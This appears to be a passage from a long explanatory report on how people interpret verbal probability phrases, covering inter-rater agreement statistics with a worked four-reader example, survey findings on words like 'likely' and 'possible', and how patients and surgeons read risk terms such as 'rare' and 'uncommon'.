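For "possible", the maximum is 3,033 and the index is 0.76. But the adjustment assumes that at least one reader could be at each end of the scale. With four readers, none can be at 100 if the average is below 25, and none can be at 0 if it is above 75. The index therefore doesn't work properly for "unlikely", which averages 20. For such small panels, it is better to report how far readers differ in percentage points.

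Researchers usually count an *r*_wg of 0.70 as good agreement. O'Neill traces this cutoff largely to a phone call, and argues that no single cutoff makes sense for indices that use such different references.

A high agreement score can easily make readers seem closer than they are. For example, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two people rate each of 8,617 texts, such as translations and summaries, for four qualities on five-point scales. They report an overall score of 0.84, using the maximum variance as the reference, and conclude that the ratings are reliable. On a five-point scale the maximum variance is 4, and two people who differ by one point have a variance of 0.5. If every pair had differed by exactly one point, the score would have been 0.875. A score of 0.84 corresponds to a typical gap of slightly more than one point out of a possible four.

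### Readers on either side of a threshold

Differences between readings matter most when they lead people to act differently. Suppose the four readers are organising a picnic and will move it indoors if they think the chance of rain is at least 40%. When the reply calls rain "possible", A and B keep the picnic outdoors while C and D move it indoors, so four of the six pairs of readers make opposite decisions. All four readers keep it outdoors if the reply says "unlikely" and move it indoors if it says "likely".

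The result depends on the threshold. At 20%, "unlikely" splits the panel in half, while "possible" separates only A from the others, even though "possible" has twice the standard deviation. Even "likely" would divide the readers if the threshold were 70%, because A reads it as 65%. We can't tell whether a spread of 5 points is harmless without knowing what people will do with an answer.

Small average differences can hide disagreements of this kind in medicine too. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2024) describes two experts who classified 33 recordings of babies' heartbeats during labour as normal, suspicious or pathological. The experts differed by only 0.3 of a category on average. They agreed on 23 recordings and were one category apart on the other 10, and Vanbelle and colleagues note that such differences can lead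 to different treatment.

Applying the same threshold to every reader separates the effect of interpretation from differences in caution. Researchers can also plot the share of readers whose interpretation is above each threshold from 0 to 100%, so they don't have to guess where people would act. Unlike counting the readings that fall within an intended range, using a threshold doesn't require an intended meaning.

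### Phrases, readers and what remains

The statistics so far treat each phrase separately. For every phrase in the table, A's number is the lowest or tied for lowest, and D's is the highest or tied for highest. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from people who read every phrase low or high, and an analysis of variance can estimate how much.

It treats each reading as a sum of four parts:

reading = overall average + phrase effect + reader effect + residual

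The phrase effect is the phrase's average minus the overall average, and the reader effect is the reader's average minus the overall average. For A's reading of "possible", these are −6.7 and −13.3. Adding them to the overall average of 41.7% gives a predicted reading of 21.7%. A actually said 10%, so the residual is −11.7. This means A reads "possible" unusually low, even for someone who tends to read phrases low.

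Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give the standard method for turning these effects into variances. With *n* phrases and *k* readers, it begins with three mean squares:

- MS_phrase = *k* × (sum of squared phrase effects) ÷ (*n* − 1)
- MS_reader = *n* × (sum of squared reader effects) ÷ (*k* − 1)
- MS_residual = (sum of squared residuals) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(*k* − 1))

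The panel has *n* = 3 and *k* = 4, and its mean squares are 2,633.3, 333.3 and 66.7. The first two are inflated, because the averages would differ somewhat by chance even if all the phrases meant the same and no reader ran high or low. Subtracting the residual mean square corrects for this:

- phrase variance = (MS_phrase − MS_residual) ÷ *k* = 641.7
- reader variance = (MS_reader − MS_residual) ÷ *n* = 88.9
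- residual variance = MS_residual = 66.7

The total is 797.2. Phrases account for about 80% of it, consistent differences between readers for 11%, and the residual for 8%.

Kucharski analysed his quiz with a similar model, which gave each phrase its own effect and allowed each person to lean high or low. However, he used a beta regression, which suits answers between 0 and 100%. He also included each phrase's position in the list and found that later phrases received slightly higher estimates. Without the position term, this shift would have been part of the residual.

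### A reliability coefficient that depends on the phrases

The reliability coefficient for a single reader is the phrase variance divided by the total variance, which is 641.7/797.2, or about 0.80. Researchers call this the absolute-agreement coefficient because consistent differences between readers lower it. A coefficient of 0.80 is usually considered good. It suggests that one person's readings of these phrases give us a fairly good idea of how the phrases differ for everyone else.

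Now suppose the researcher had left out "likely". The other eight readings stay exactly as they were, but the results look very different:

| | All three phrases | Without "likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase variance | 641.7 | 97.9 |
| Reader variance | 88.9 | 166.7 |
| Residual variance | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Reliability coefficient | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Removing "likely" lowers the coefficient to about 0.30, although the readers' answers are unchanged. "Likely" averages 70%, far above the other two phrases, whose averages are only 15 points apart, so it supplied most of the phrase variance. Removing it also raises the reader variance, because "likely" was the phrase the panel almost agreed on.

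The disagreement itself has grown much less than the coefficient suggests. The typical distance of a reading from its phrase's average is the square root of the sum of the reader and residual variances. It is 12.5 points with all three phrases and 15 points with the remaining two. Dropping "possible" instead, and keeping "unlikely" and "likely", would have raised the coefficient to 0.96. A researcher could thus report a coefficient as low as 0.30 or as high as 0.96 for the same four people, depending on which two words they chose to analyse.

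Vanbelle and colleagues explain this by separating agreement from reliability, which medical researchers often use interchangeably. Agreement is how close people's ratings of the same thing are. Reliability is how well the ratings distinguish between different things despite rating errors, so it depends on how varied those things are. A set of phrases that runs from "almost no chance" to "will happen" will therefore produce a high reliability coefficient quite easily, even if people disagree a lot about the phrases in the middle.

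Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw. *Assessing reliability in neuroimaging research through intra-class effect decomposition (ICED)* quotes critics who call such coefficients "an extremely misleading criterion" for judging a measuring instrument, because they mix the instrument's precision with the variety of what it measures. The paper defends them because a diagnostic test has to tell people apart, and a coefficient that is sensitive to differences between people shows whether it can. Both sides have a point, but the defence applies to readers only when the aim is to see whether they can tell phrases apart. Someone who wants to know how far two readers of one reply will differ needs the spread in percentage points. The coefficient can't be calculated for a single reply, because there is no variation between phrases.

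The reliability coefficient also depends on how many readers are averaged, because the formula divides the reader and residual variances by the number of readers. For "unlikely" and "possible" alone, the coefficient is 0.30 for a single reader but would be 0.98 for the average of 100 such readers. The 0.98 would fairly describe how precisely the study had estimated the difference between the two phrases, but a report that gives only that figure could lead people to think, wrongly, that the readers agreed.

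### Separating interpretation from noise

Reader A read "possible" 11.7 points lower than the model predicted. A may always take the word to mean a remote chance, while reading "unlikely" and "likely" in a more ordinary way. Statisticians would call this an interaction between reader and phrase. But A read the phrase only once, so the gap could also be within-reader variation.

Liljequist and colleagues combine the two into a single "noise" term, which is fine if the researcher only wants the coefficient. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI from the Stanford AIMS Lab, stresses that no statistical method can separate the two without repeated trials.

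Suppose the panel reads all three replies again a week later. The variance of the noise is half the average squared difference between a person's two readings of the same phrase. If this squared difference averages 100, a change of about 10 points, the noise variance is 50. That leaves about 17 of the original 67 for lasting interactions between readers and phrases. If people typically change their answers by only 4 points, the noise variance is 8 and about 59 remains. In that case, most of the residual comes from people interpreting particular words differently, which a better questionnaire wouldn't remove.

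Even the reader effect may include something temporary. If D was in a gloomy mood and overestimated the chance of rain in every reply, a single session would make this look like a permanent feature of how D reads. A second session on another day would help too, if D's mood had changed.

Repeated readings can't replace additional readers, however. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows a similar problem in simulated ratings of 120 short texts. Three language models rated every text five times with each of four wordings of the instructions. When the same model rated the texts again with the same wording, the agreement was 0.91 to 0.94. But the reliability of a single rating fell to 0.74 once Kishore counted differences between models and wordings as error. One model's consistency was no evidence that the others would agree with it, just as A answering 10% every time would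 be no evidence about D. Four ratings spread over two models and two wordings gave a reliability of 0.88, whereas five repeats from one model with one wording gave 0.78.

### Krippendorff's alpha and intraclass correlation

Published studies often report Krippendorff's alpha, which looks quite different from the coefficient above but measures much the same thing. It compares two kinds of disagreement:

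alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For numerical readings, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two people's readings of the same phrase. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two readings in the table, whichever phrases they belong to. In the panel these are 311 and 1,212, so alpha is 0.74.

Without "likely", the observed disagreement is 450, the expected disagreement is only 514, and alpha drops to about 0.13. This is because two readings of the same phrase now typically differ by 21 points (the square root of 450) and any two readings in the table by 23 (the square root of 514), so knowing which phrase someone read hardly helps predict their reading. Hughes lists customary labels for alpha values, and under them the panel's agreement would drop from "substantial" to "slight", although he suggests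 that suitable thresholds may depend on the context.

The reliability coefficient in the previous table is an intraclass correlation, the ratio of the variance of interest to the total variance. Hughes shows that alpha for numerical data is also an intraclass correlation, but based on a simpler model that doesn't separate consistent reader differences from other noise. When there are few phrases, as in the panel, the usual formula for alpha underestimates how much the phrases vary, which is mainly why it gives 0.74 and not 0.80.

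The consistency coefficient, another member of the family, leaves the reader variance out of the total. *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient* describes it as a measure of whether raters put things in the same order, even if some give higher numbers throughout. The panel's consistency coefficient is 0.91 with all three phrases and 0.63 without "likely". Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both the consistency and absolute agreement coefficients when they differ, because the gap shows that some raters consistently score higher than others. Absolute agreement is more relevant for people who will act on an answer. For example, A and D both think "possible" conveys at least as much chance as "unlikely", but they would hold the picnic in different places.

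The choice also depends on how the researcher collected the data. The absolute-agreement formula above requires every person to read every phrase, but online studies often show each participant only some of them. Alpha can still be calculated in that case, as the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter notes, because it uses whichever pairs of readings are available.

### Five readers compared with a hundred

A spread estimated from only a few readers is very uncertain. Suppose the standard deviation of a group's readings is 15 points. If readings follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 9 to 43 points with five readers, and from about 13 to 17 with a hundred. With five readers, you therefore can't tell whether a phrase has a fairly precise meaning or almost none.

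These intervals are only a rough guide, because real readings are confined to a scale, often rounded and sometimes clustered in separate groups. For the panel's four readings of "possible", the same formula gives an interval of 11 to 71 points for the standard deviation, which can't exceed 58 for four readings between 0 and 100.

Comparing how far readers differ on two phrases is harder still. If different people read each phrase, a study with five readers per phrase can establish a difference only when one standard deviation is about three times the other. With a hundred readers per phrase, a ratio of about 1.2 is enough. A small pilot study may show that people disagree far more about "possible" than about "almost certain", but it will rarely show whether they disagree more about "probable" or "likely".

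The share of readers on each side of a threshold is just as uncertain. If two of four readers would move the picnic, the 95% interval for the share in the wider population is roughly 7% to 93%. If 50 of 100 would, it is about 40% to 60%.

Reliability coefficients also depend on the sample of phrases, so adding readers is not always enough to estimate them precisely. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance between the three language models was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval was this wide despite 7,200 ratings because there were only three models. Estimating how much phrases vary would be difficult for the same reason in a study with three phrases and thousands of readers.

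The bootstrap is one way to estimate this uncertainty. It recalculates the coefficient for many random selections from the original data. Hughes applies it to 12 items that four people had sorted into categories. Alpha for these items is 0.74, the same as for the panel, and the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 1.00. Removing a single item, on which all four people had chosen different categories, raises alpha to 0.86. Hughes selects whole items at random, and found in simulations that another common bootstrap method produced 95% intervals that were much too narrow, containing the true value only 74% of the time.

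## Why one probability word gets many values

In 2018, Dutch researchers asked 881 people to mark on a slider from 0 to 100% what chance each of 29 common words and phrases conveys. For the Dutch equivalent of "probable", the middle 90% of answers ran from 41% to 86%. The researchers chose phrases that appeared often on a popular news site and put each one in a short, deliberately bland sentence, such as "It is likely that this plan succeeds". Nobody knew which plan it was, so people had little except the word to base their answers on.

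People agreed more about words near the ends of the scale. The middle 90% of answers spanned about 20 points for "always", "certain" and "impossible" and 26 for "almost always", but 44 for "sometimes" and up to 50 for the vaguest phrases. Still, about one person in 20 put "never" at 32% or higher, though some of them may have misread the word or mishandled the slider.

Budescu and Wallsten report the same pattern in English, except that people also agree about phrases that mean 50%, such as "even odds". Readings near 0 and 100% have little room to vary, which could explain much of the agreement there. But readings near 50% have the most room, so the choice of word must matter too. The Dutch list had no phrase like "even odds". The most common answer for "maybe" and "possible" was 50%, but many people gave much lower numbers.

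### Stable averages and divided readers

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the average probabilities that people gave to 52 expressions in 20 studies. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The studies differed in their instructions, contexts and types of question, but the averages for most expressions varied only modestly between studies. "Always" averaged 98%, "certain" 95%, and "never" and "impossible" 1%. Mosteller and Youtz also reviewed evidence that meanings had held steady over 20 years, and thought the averages might be good enough to base a standard vocabulary on.

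In *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022) similarly pooled results from 21 articles published between 1967 and 2018. They kept the 35 expressions that at least four investigations had covered. The pooled averages rise fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". The largest gap between neighbouring expressions is 12 points, from "perhaps" at 50% to "reasonably possible" at 62%. Vogel and colleagues conclude that there is a common "across-study" consensus about these expressions.

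The consensus on what "probable" means is between averages, and individual readers can still be 45 points apart. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of how people understand such phrases, describes general agreement between groups alongside large differences between individuals. Both can be true because high and low readings largely cancel out in an average. Suppose readings of a phrase have a standard deviation of 15 points, and two studies each ask 70 people, the median sample size in Vogel's collection. The two averages will typically differ by about 2 points, while two people picked at random will typically differ by about 17.

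The averages vary more than this. *Probabilistic Connotations of Carcinogen Hazard Classifications* (Spedden and Ryan, 1992) lists averages for "probable" from ten of the studies that Mosteller and Youtz collected, and they range from 62 to 80%. With a standard deviation of 15 points and samples of those sizes, chance would produce a range of only about 7 points. For "possible", the averages from nine studies range from 27 to 55%. The people, the questions or the contexts must therefore have made some difference.

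Vogel and colleagues tested whether studies of the same expression differed by more than chance, and found very clear evidence that they did for 29 of the 35 expressions. The results for the other six, which include "remote" and "virtually certain", are weak evidence of agreement because only four studies covered each one, too few to detect any but large differences.

The order of the words' averages varies less from study to study than the averages themselves. In all nine studies that tested both words, "probable" averaged higher than "possible". *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (Kong, Barnett and Mosteller) asked medical professionals about 12 expressions and compared the averages for seven of them with those from an earlier study. The seven expressions were in the same order in both studies, although their averages differed.

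An average can also be a number that hardly anyone gave. Spedden and Ryan asked 76 graduate students in health management to imagine that scientists had classified a chemical as a "possible" human carcinogen, and to rate it from 0% (definitely does not cause cancer) to 100% (definitely does). The average was 43%, well within the range of earlier studies, but only three of the 76 students gave an answer from 31% to 49%. The most common answer was 50%, and many answers were far lower. The order of the averages can also mislead. "Probable" averaged well above "possible", but 11 of the 76 students rated "probable" the same as "possible" or lower.

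When researchers report that a population agrees about "likely", they usually mean that another sample would give a similar average. This helps predict how a large audience will read the word on the whole, but Ruth can't infer from it whether Owen reads the word as she does.

### Personal vocabularies

People choose very different words for the same chance. Budescu and Wallsten describe an experiment in which 20 people came up with 111 phrases for 11 probabilities, and another in which 40 forecasters used 148 phrases. When 21 people each picked eight phrases from a list of 64 to cover the whole probability scale, only eight phrases were chosen by more than five people, and 20 were chosen by only one.

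The other probability phrases a person uses may affect what "likely" means to them. Suppose Ruth also uses "very likely" and "almost certain", while Owen uses nothing between "likely" and "certain". Owen's "likely" then has to cover high chances that Ruth would describe with stronger phrases. This would help explain why he reads "likely" as 90% and she reads it as 60%.

Vogel and colleagues cite an experiment that supports this idea, in which a phrase's position in a person's own list was a good guide to its meaning. Twenty-nine students at the University of Maryland each chose seven phrases and ranked them from lowest to highest probability. Of the 102 different phrases they chose, 38 appeared in more than one list, and 25 of these had different ranks in different lists. "Almost certain", for example, ranked anywhere from third to sixth out of seven.

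The students then used their phrases to describe 100 spinners and 100 possible future events, such as scientists finding a cure for AIDS within five years. This showed which probabilities each student used each phrase for. The researchers compared the phrases of every pair of students and found that phrases with the same rank were the most alike in use, even when the words were different. Difference in rank had an average correlation of 0.64 with how the phrases compared in use. Two measures based on the students' membership functions had slightly lower correlations, of 0.54 to 0.59.

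This suggests that people divide up the scale in similar ways but attach different words to the parts. However, the task itself created some of the similarity. The seven slots for phrases were evenly spaced beside a scale marked 0, 50 and 100%, and the students were encouraged to fill in the two ends and the middle first, so phrases with the same rank were bound to have fairly similar values. Everyone's list was also the same length, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when one person has more words for high chances than another, as in the example of Ruth and Owen.

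The differences between people appear with more than one way of asking. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz had people give a number for each phrase, give the range of numbers that suited it, and choose the phrases that suited each number. The three methods gave highly consistent results.

Vocabulary can't explain all of the spread, because people also rate numerical chances differently. In a study that Budescu and Wallsten review, children and adolescents rated sentences about a pupil's chances at school on a line without numbers. Some sentences used words such as "doubtful", and others gave figures such as a one-in-four chance. The ratings varied about as much for the figures as for the words. This problem may be smaller when readers answer in percentages, since anyone who reads "a 25% chance" can write 25.

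### Negative wording

People place "unlikely" further from 50% than "likely". In the Dutch survey, "likely" averaged 75% and "unlikely" averaged 16%, rather than the 25% that symmetry would predict. Reagan and colleagues found the same pattern in English, where positive expressions were closer to 50% than their negatives, except in phrases containing "chance".

Mosteller and Youtz offer a rule that roughly predicts these averages. Adding "very" halves a word's distance from the nearer end of the scale, and adding a negative such as "un-" halves that distance but measures it from the opposite end. If "likely" means 70%, it is 30 points from the top, so "very likely" should be 15 points from the top, at 85%, and "unlikely" 15 points from the bottom, at 15%. "Very unlikely" should then be at 7.5%. The Dutch average for "likely" is 75%, so the rule predicts 12.5% for "unlikely", a little below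 the actual 16%. The rule describes only averages, so it may not hold for an individual reader who takes "likely" to mean 90%.

Adding a negative can also change how precise a word is. People largely agree that "impossible" means 0%, but "possible" literally covers anything above 0%. Mosteller and Youtz found that some people interpret "possible" literally, while others connect it with rare events, as in "barely possible". This probably explains the two groups described earlier, since people who read the word literally may well settle on 50%, while those who have rare events in mind will give a number close to 0.

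The negative forms of "certain" are vaguer than the word itself. The Dutch participants put "certain" close to 100%, but their answers for "uncertain" were about as scattered as those for "maybe". Many people's numbers for the two words added up to about 150%, so they took "uncertain" to mean roughly even odds rather than the opposite of "certain". Teigen cites a study in which people's numbers for "not certain" ranged from 5 to 70%.

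Evidence from climate reports suggests that negative wording can cause trouble even when the word itself is fairly precise. In *Never Say 'Not'* (2011), Smithson, Budescu and colleagues reanalysed the climate volunteers' answers and found that negative wording harmed their judgements. Among readers who saw no numbers, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, far above the 7.5% that Mosteller and Youtz's rule would predict. The sentences were about particular scientific findings, and readers had to work out what was unlikely as well as how unlikely it was. A short sentence about an unnamed plan is much less demanding to read, so the Dutch results may understate how much trouble negatives cause in ordinary text.

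### Directionality

Teigen uses the term *directionality* for the difference between encouraging phrases such as "it is possible" and warning ones such as "it is not certain". A phrase is positive if it points to the event happening and negative if it points to the event not happening, whether or not the event is welcome. "A high risk of infection" is directionally positive because it points to the infection happening.

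One way to find a phrase's direction is to ask people to complete a sentence with a reason. People complete "It is possible that she will win the match, because..." with the player's strengths, and "It is uncertain that she will win the match, because..." with her opponent's. A second test is to add "very", which raises the chance a positive phrase conveys and lowers the chance a negative one conveys. "Very likely" is higher than "likely", and "very unlikely" is lower than "unlikely".

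In his award speech, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* (Teigen, 2025), Teigen recalls an early demonstration that a phrase can point towards an event happening and still suggest a lower probability than a phrase that points away from it. One forecaster said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and another said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds of the people he asked thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. He told a separate group that the price did reach $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right. Two thirds chose the first, whose forecast pointed towards the event happening but suggested a lower probability.

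People agree much more about a phrase's direction than about its probability. Almost everyone treats "possible" as positive and "uncertain" as negative, whatever number they would give. Differences in direction therefore can't be the main reason readers give different numbers for the same phrase. Because of this agreement, a spread in percentages can exaggerate how differently people understand a text. For example, two readers who put "possible" at 20% and 50% may both take it as a reason for hope.

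Numbers give less clear guidance than phrases about what to do. In the experiment where most people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working and few endorsed one that was "quite uncertain", another group saw only a numerical probability. Of these, 58% recommended the treatment and 42% advised against it. Although they all saw the same probability, they were more divided about what to do than the people who read either phrase.

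A few phrases have an unclear direction, most of them for low chances. In "a small probability", the word "probability" draws attention to the event happening and "small" to it not happening, so people may give reasons on either side. The choice between such a phrase and a plain negative also affects judgments other than the probability itself. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report eight experiments with 4,150 participants. People thought scientists agreed less about an outcome when it was described with a negative term such as "unlikely" than with a positive one such as "a small probability".

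### Events and amounts

Most of the studies above cover events that either happen or don't. Many predictions are about amounts, such as how long a battery will last or how much a road will cost, and for these the usual numbers given to probability words can be badly wrong.

Teigen and his colleagues showed people a chart of the possible costs of a highway project. A cost between 100 and 110 million dollars, the middle of the range, had only a 16% chance, but 79% of participants called it "likely". Few said the same of costs at the top or bottom of the range, although these also had a 16% chance. People seem to have used "likely" to mean typical, which doesn't require a chance above 50%.

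"Possible" works differently. In another of Teigen's examples, a lottery had 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. He asked students to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win...", and most wrote $1,000. When he changed "possible" to "almost impossible", they wrote $1,000 again. Both phrases seemed natural for a one-in-a-thousand chance, because "possible" drew attention to the best prize.

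The ibuprofen reply could cause this kind of confusion, since pain relief is a matter of degree. If Daniel takes "will likely ease the pain" to describe the typical amount of relief, while Ruth takes it to mean the chance of any relief, their percentages measure different things. People's numbers also depend on how common and how serious the event is, which matters most for risk statements.

### Language and translation

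Mosteller and Youtz describe the effects of translation as mild, but other comparisons found larger ones. When researchers compared English phrases with their French, German and Chinese counterparts, the averages differed, and the French and Chinese answers were much more scattered than the English ones. Vogel and colleagues cite a comparison of British, Greek and Malaysian participants in which the order of 23 expressions was relatively stable but the numbers differed considerably between nationalities. Whether the effect is mild may depend on whether one looks at the order of the phrases or their values.

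A phrase may also lose an ambiguity in translation. Ruth Beyth-Marom tested her phrases in Hebrew and found little variation for "possible", the word that divides English speakers most. Spedden and Ryan suggest that translation may be the reason. If they are right, the two camps exist partly because of the English word rather than how people think about chance. But English is not a special case, since the Dutch word for "possible" also produced a wide range of answers.

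Directionality appears to translate well. Researchers have demonstrated it in English, Norwegian, French, Chinese and Japanese. However, Teigen cites a study of Chinese-English bilinguals in which the effects were stronger in their native language. Someone reading in a second language may understand the approximate chance but miss some of the encouragement or warning.

None of this explains why people who share a language differ so much. The Dutch researchers excluded the eight participants whose native language wasn't Dutch, and the remaining 881 still disagreed widely.

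### Age, sex and profession

In the Dutch survey, people who worked with statistics interpreted probability phrases much like everyone else. The survey included 226 people who described themselves as statisticians or regularly did statistical analyses, and 655 who did not. For every phrase, the two groups' averages were within 4 points of each other. The statisticians may have agreed with each other slightly more about phrases near the ends of the scale, but they were just as divided as everyone else about those in the middle. The survey found no notable differences between men and women either.

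A 4-point gap between statisticians and others accounts for very little of the spread. For "probable", the middle 90% of answers covered 45 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 14 points if the answers follow a bell curve. Even if the two groups differed by the full 4 points on this word, that difference would explain less than 2% of the variance.

Other studies found small differences between groups. Kong and colleagues report nearly identical median values from physicians, medical students and other medical professionals. In the CAPphrase quiz, Kucharski found that people aged 55 to 64 gave estimates about 3% lower than people aged 35 to 44, a gap as small as that between American and British participants.

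These comparisons leave out many of the people who might differ most. Eleven of the studies that Vogel and colleagues pooled used students, and only one asked patients. Even among the Dutch participants who weren't statisticians, 58% had an academic education. Kucharski saw some trend with education in his quiz, so a sample with more people who left school early might show larger differences between groups.

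## How readers differ over risk statements

Patients often learn that a medicine can cause a side effect, but not how often it did so in trials. *PlainPairs* (2026) compares the text for prescribers on US drug labels with the text for patients. It found a percentage in 91.5% of the adverse reactions sections for prescribers, but in only 3.3% of the Medication Guides for patients.

In the Dutch survey, people read about an unnamed plan and had little information besides the probability word. A risk statement gives readers a harm to consider, but usually omits several facts they would need to estimate the risk as a number.

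### What "serious complications are uncommon" leaves open

Suppose Ruth, Daniel and Owen are each about to have their tonsils out, and their surgeon tells them that "serious complications are uncommon". Even if they agreed exactly on what "uncommon" means, they could still have different risks in mind.

Readers may disagree about which event the sentence describes. Ruth might count anything that would keep her in hospital overnight, while Owen counts only what could kill or permanently injure him. It is also unclear whether the surgeon means the chance of each complication or the chance of having at least one. Both interpretations are reasonable, but they can differ almost tenfold. If there are ten serious complications, each with an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of having at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%.

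The sentence doesn't give a time span either. Daniel may be thinking of the operation itself and Ruth of the weeks afterwards. The omission matters even more for medicines people take for years, since a monthly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 1.2% over a year.

The risk statement also doesn't specify which patients it covers. The surgeon may have in mind everyone who has the operation, including people much older and sicker than Owen. Owen might therefore adjust the risk downwards, or assume that the surgeon has already done so. Comparisons with other groups can also change how a risk feels. Windschitl, Martin and Flugstad, in *Context and the Interpretation of Likelihood Information*, told people how common fictitious diseases were in two groups, such as women and men. At a given rate among women, people saw women as more vulnerable when the rate among men was lower.

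Some risk statements omit the size of the risk, but readers may infer one anyway. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) gives the example of processed meat, which the International Agency for Research on Cancer placed in its top category of carcinogens in 2015. The category reflects whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the chance, and the announcement caused widespread alarm largely because this distinction was unclear.

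Finally, Daniel may start from a different belief about the operation because his brother bled badly after it, and Ruth may suspect that the surgeon is putting things gently. Researchers have studied both influences in some detail.

### "Rare" and "common" side effects

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed English-language studies of how lay adults understand health risks. In 24 of them, people gave numerical estimates for verbal terms. The review covered 145 terms, but only 45 appeared in more than one study.

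The European Commission's guideline for medicine leaflets assigns a frequency to each of five terms that describe how common side effects are. The table compares four of these terms with the review's pooled averages, which come from studies of various health risks, not only side effects.

| Term | Official frequency | Average lay reading | Lowest and highest individual readings |
|---|---|---|---|
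| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 0 and 80% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 18% | 0 and 90% |
| Common | 1–10% | 59% | 10 and 100% |
| Very common | over 10% | 60% | 5 and 100% |

Readers' average estimate for "rare" is a hundred times the top of its official range. In two studies with 1,053 participants in total, an average of 70% misinterpreted the official terms, and they did so more often when the term described a rarer event. The average estimate alone could not show that most people misread the terms, because a few extreme answers can also produce a high average. If nine people read "rare" as 0.05% and a tenth read it as 80%, the average would be about 8%, even though nine of the ten had understood it correctly.

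The official scale would make more sense to someone who compared side effects only with one another. A side effect that 5% of patients get is common compared with other side effects, but in everyday speech "common" describes something that happens to a large share of people.

The word "rare" accounts for only part of the overestimate. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (2026) describes a study of 120 patients taking statins, in which "rare" led to an average estimate of 18% and the equivalent number led to 2.1%. The second estimate is much closer, but still about 20 times the top of the official range for "rare". Some patients may have reported how likely they felt they were to get the side effect, rather than the risk stated in the text.

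Individual readings of "common" and "rare" overlap widely, and Andreadis and colleagues conclude from this that patients may not see a "common" outcome as more likely than a "rare" one. That conclusion is too strong, because overlap between different people's answers doesn't show that any one person confuses the terms. The person who put "rare" at 80% may have put "common" at 95%. The lowest and highest readings also come from only four studies. These extremes show that a few people read "rare" very unusually, but not how far apart two typical patients are.

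### Surgeons and lay people

In *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks*, Harris, Tran and colleagues (2022) set out to develop a standard vocabulary for describing risks in ear, nose and throat surgery. They began by asking 49 surgeons in training, all qualified doctors, how they describe risks to patients. Of these, 57% said they usually used words and 35% said numbers. Together, the surgeons listed 84 expressions, 56 of which were each listed by only one surgeon. The most common was "rare", which 33 surgeons listed.

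In the second study, 44 surgeons (many from the first study) and 60 lay people gave lowest, highest and best estimates for each of the ten most popular expressions. They could answer in any format, including "1 in 10,000", so they didn't have to round small risks up to 1% or down to zero. The lay people's best estimates were higher than the surgeons' for all ten expressions and varied more from person to person. Harris and colleagues worry that patients who overestimate risks will refuse operations they would otherwise accept.

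Lay people also gave wider personal ranges for expressions that describe small risks. The median distance between a person's lowest and highest estimates for "uncommon" was 10 points among lay people and 4.8 among surgeons. For "extremely rare", it was 2 points among lay people and 0.1 among surgeons. Both groups had a median of 20 points for "common", and the surgeons' ranges for "likely" were twice as wide as the lay people's. These figures describe how vague a word is to one person, which is separate from the finding that lay people disagreed more with each other.

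The comparison has some weaknesses. About a fifth of the surgeons' answers were missing or unusable, some because the surgeon had written only a number, which could have meant a percentage or "1 in" that number. The surgeons also interpreted words they might use themselves, while the lay people imagined hearing them from a surgeon. Budescu and Wallsten reported that people interpret phrases more broadly and closer to 50% when someone else has chosen them. That alone would raise lay readings of "rare", but it can't explain why lay readings of "likely" were also higher.

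Another likely reason is that surgeons know how often operations go wrong. In the Dutch survey, people who worked with statistics read probability words much like everyone else, but knowing statistics doesn't mean knowing how often tonsil surgery causes serious bleeding. Harris and colleagues describe an earlier study in which surgeons and anaesthetists interpreted terms for the risk of complications after an operation. The middle half of their answers for a "very high" risk ran from 20 to 50%, which would be strangely low in most other contexts. Patients awaiting surgery gave higher and more varied numbers than these clinicians.

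Official scales also use different words for the same probability, depending on the subject. A 9% chance is "common" in a European medicine leaflet and "very unlikely" in a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

For their third study, Harris and colleagues reversed the task. They showed lay people ten probabilities from 0.01% to 60%, based on what the surgeons had meant by their expressions, and asked for a phrase to describe each. Only 14 of the 94 people whose answers they analysed gave ten different phrases. Eighteen people chose "unlikely" for a 10% risk and 17 chose it for a 0.1% risk, although the first risk is a hundred times the second. Half the participants had seen "unlikely" as an example in the instructions, which may have made it more popular. Still, most people seem to have too few words for small risks, and Harris and colleagues abandoned a planned fourth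 study that would have tested a better vocabulary.

They acknowledge that patients may not need such fine distinctions. If every patient would make the same decision about an operation whether its risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, one word could cover both. It is a separate question whether a patient who can't tell the two risks apart has given informed consent.

### What readers already believe about the harm

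A *base rate* is how often something happens in general, such as how often people have serious complications after a particular kind of operation. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) tested how much base rates affect how people interpret such expressions. In one experiment, professional weather forecasters interpreted statements about medical situations. In the other, students interpreted pairs of forecasts on similar subjects. A separate group had already judged one event in each pair to be more probable than the other.

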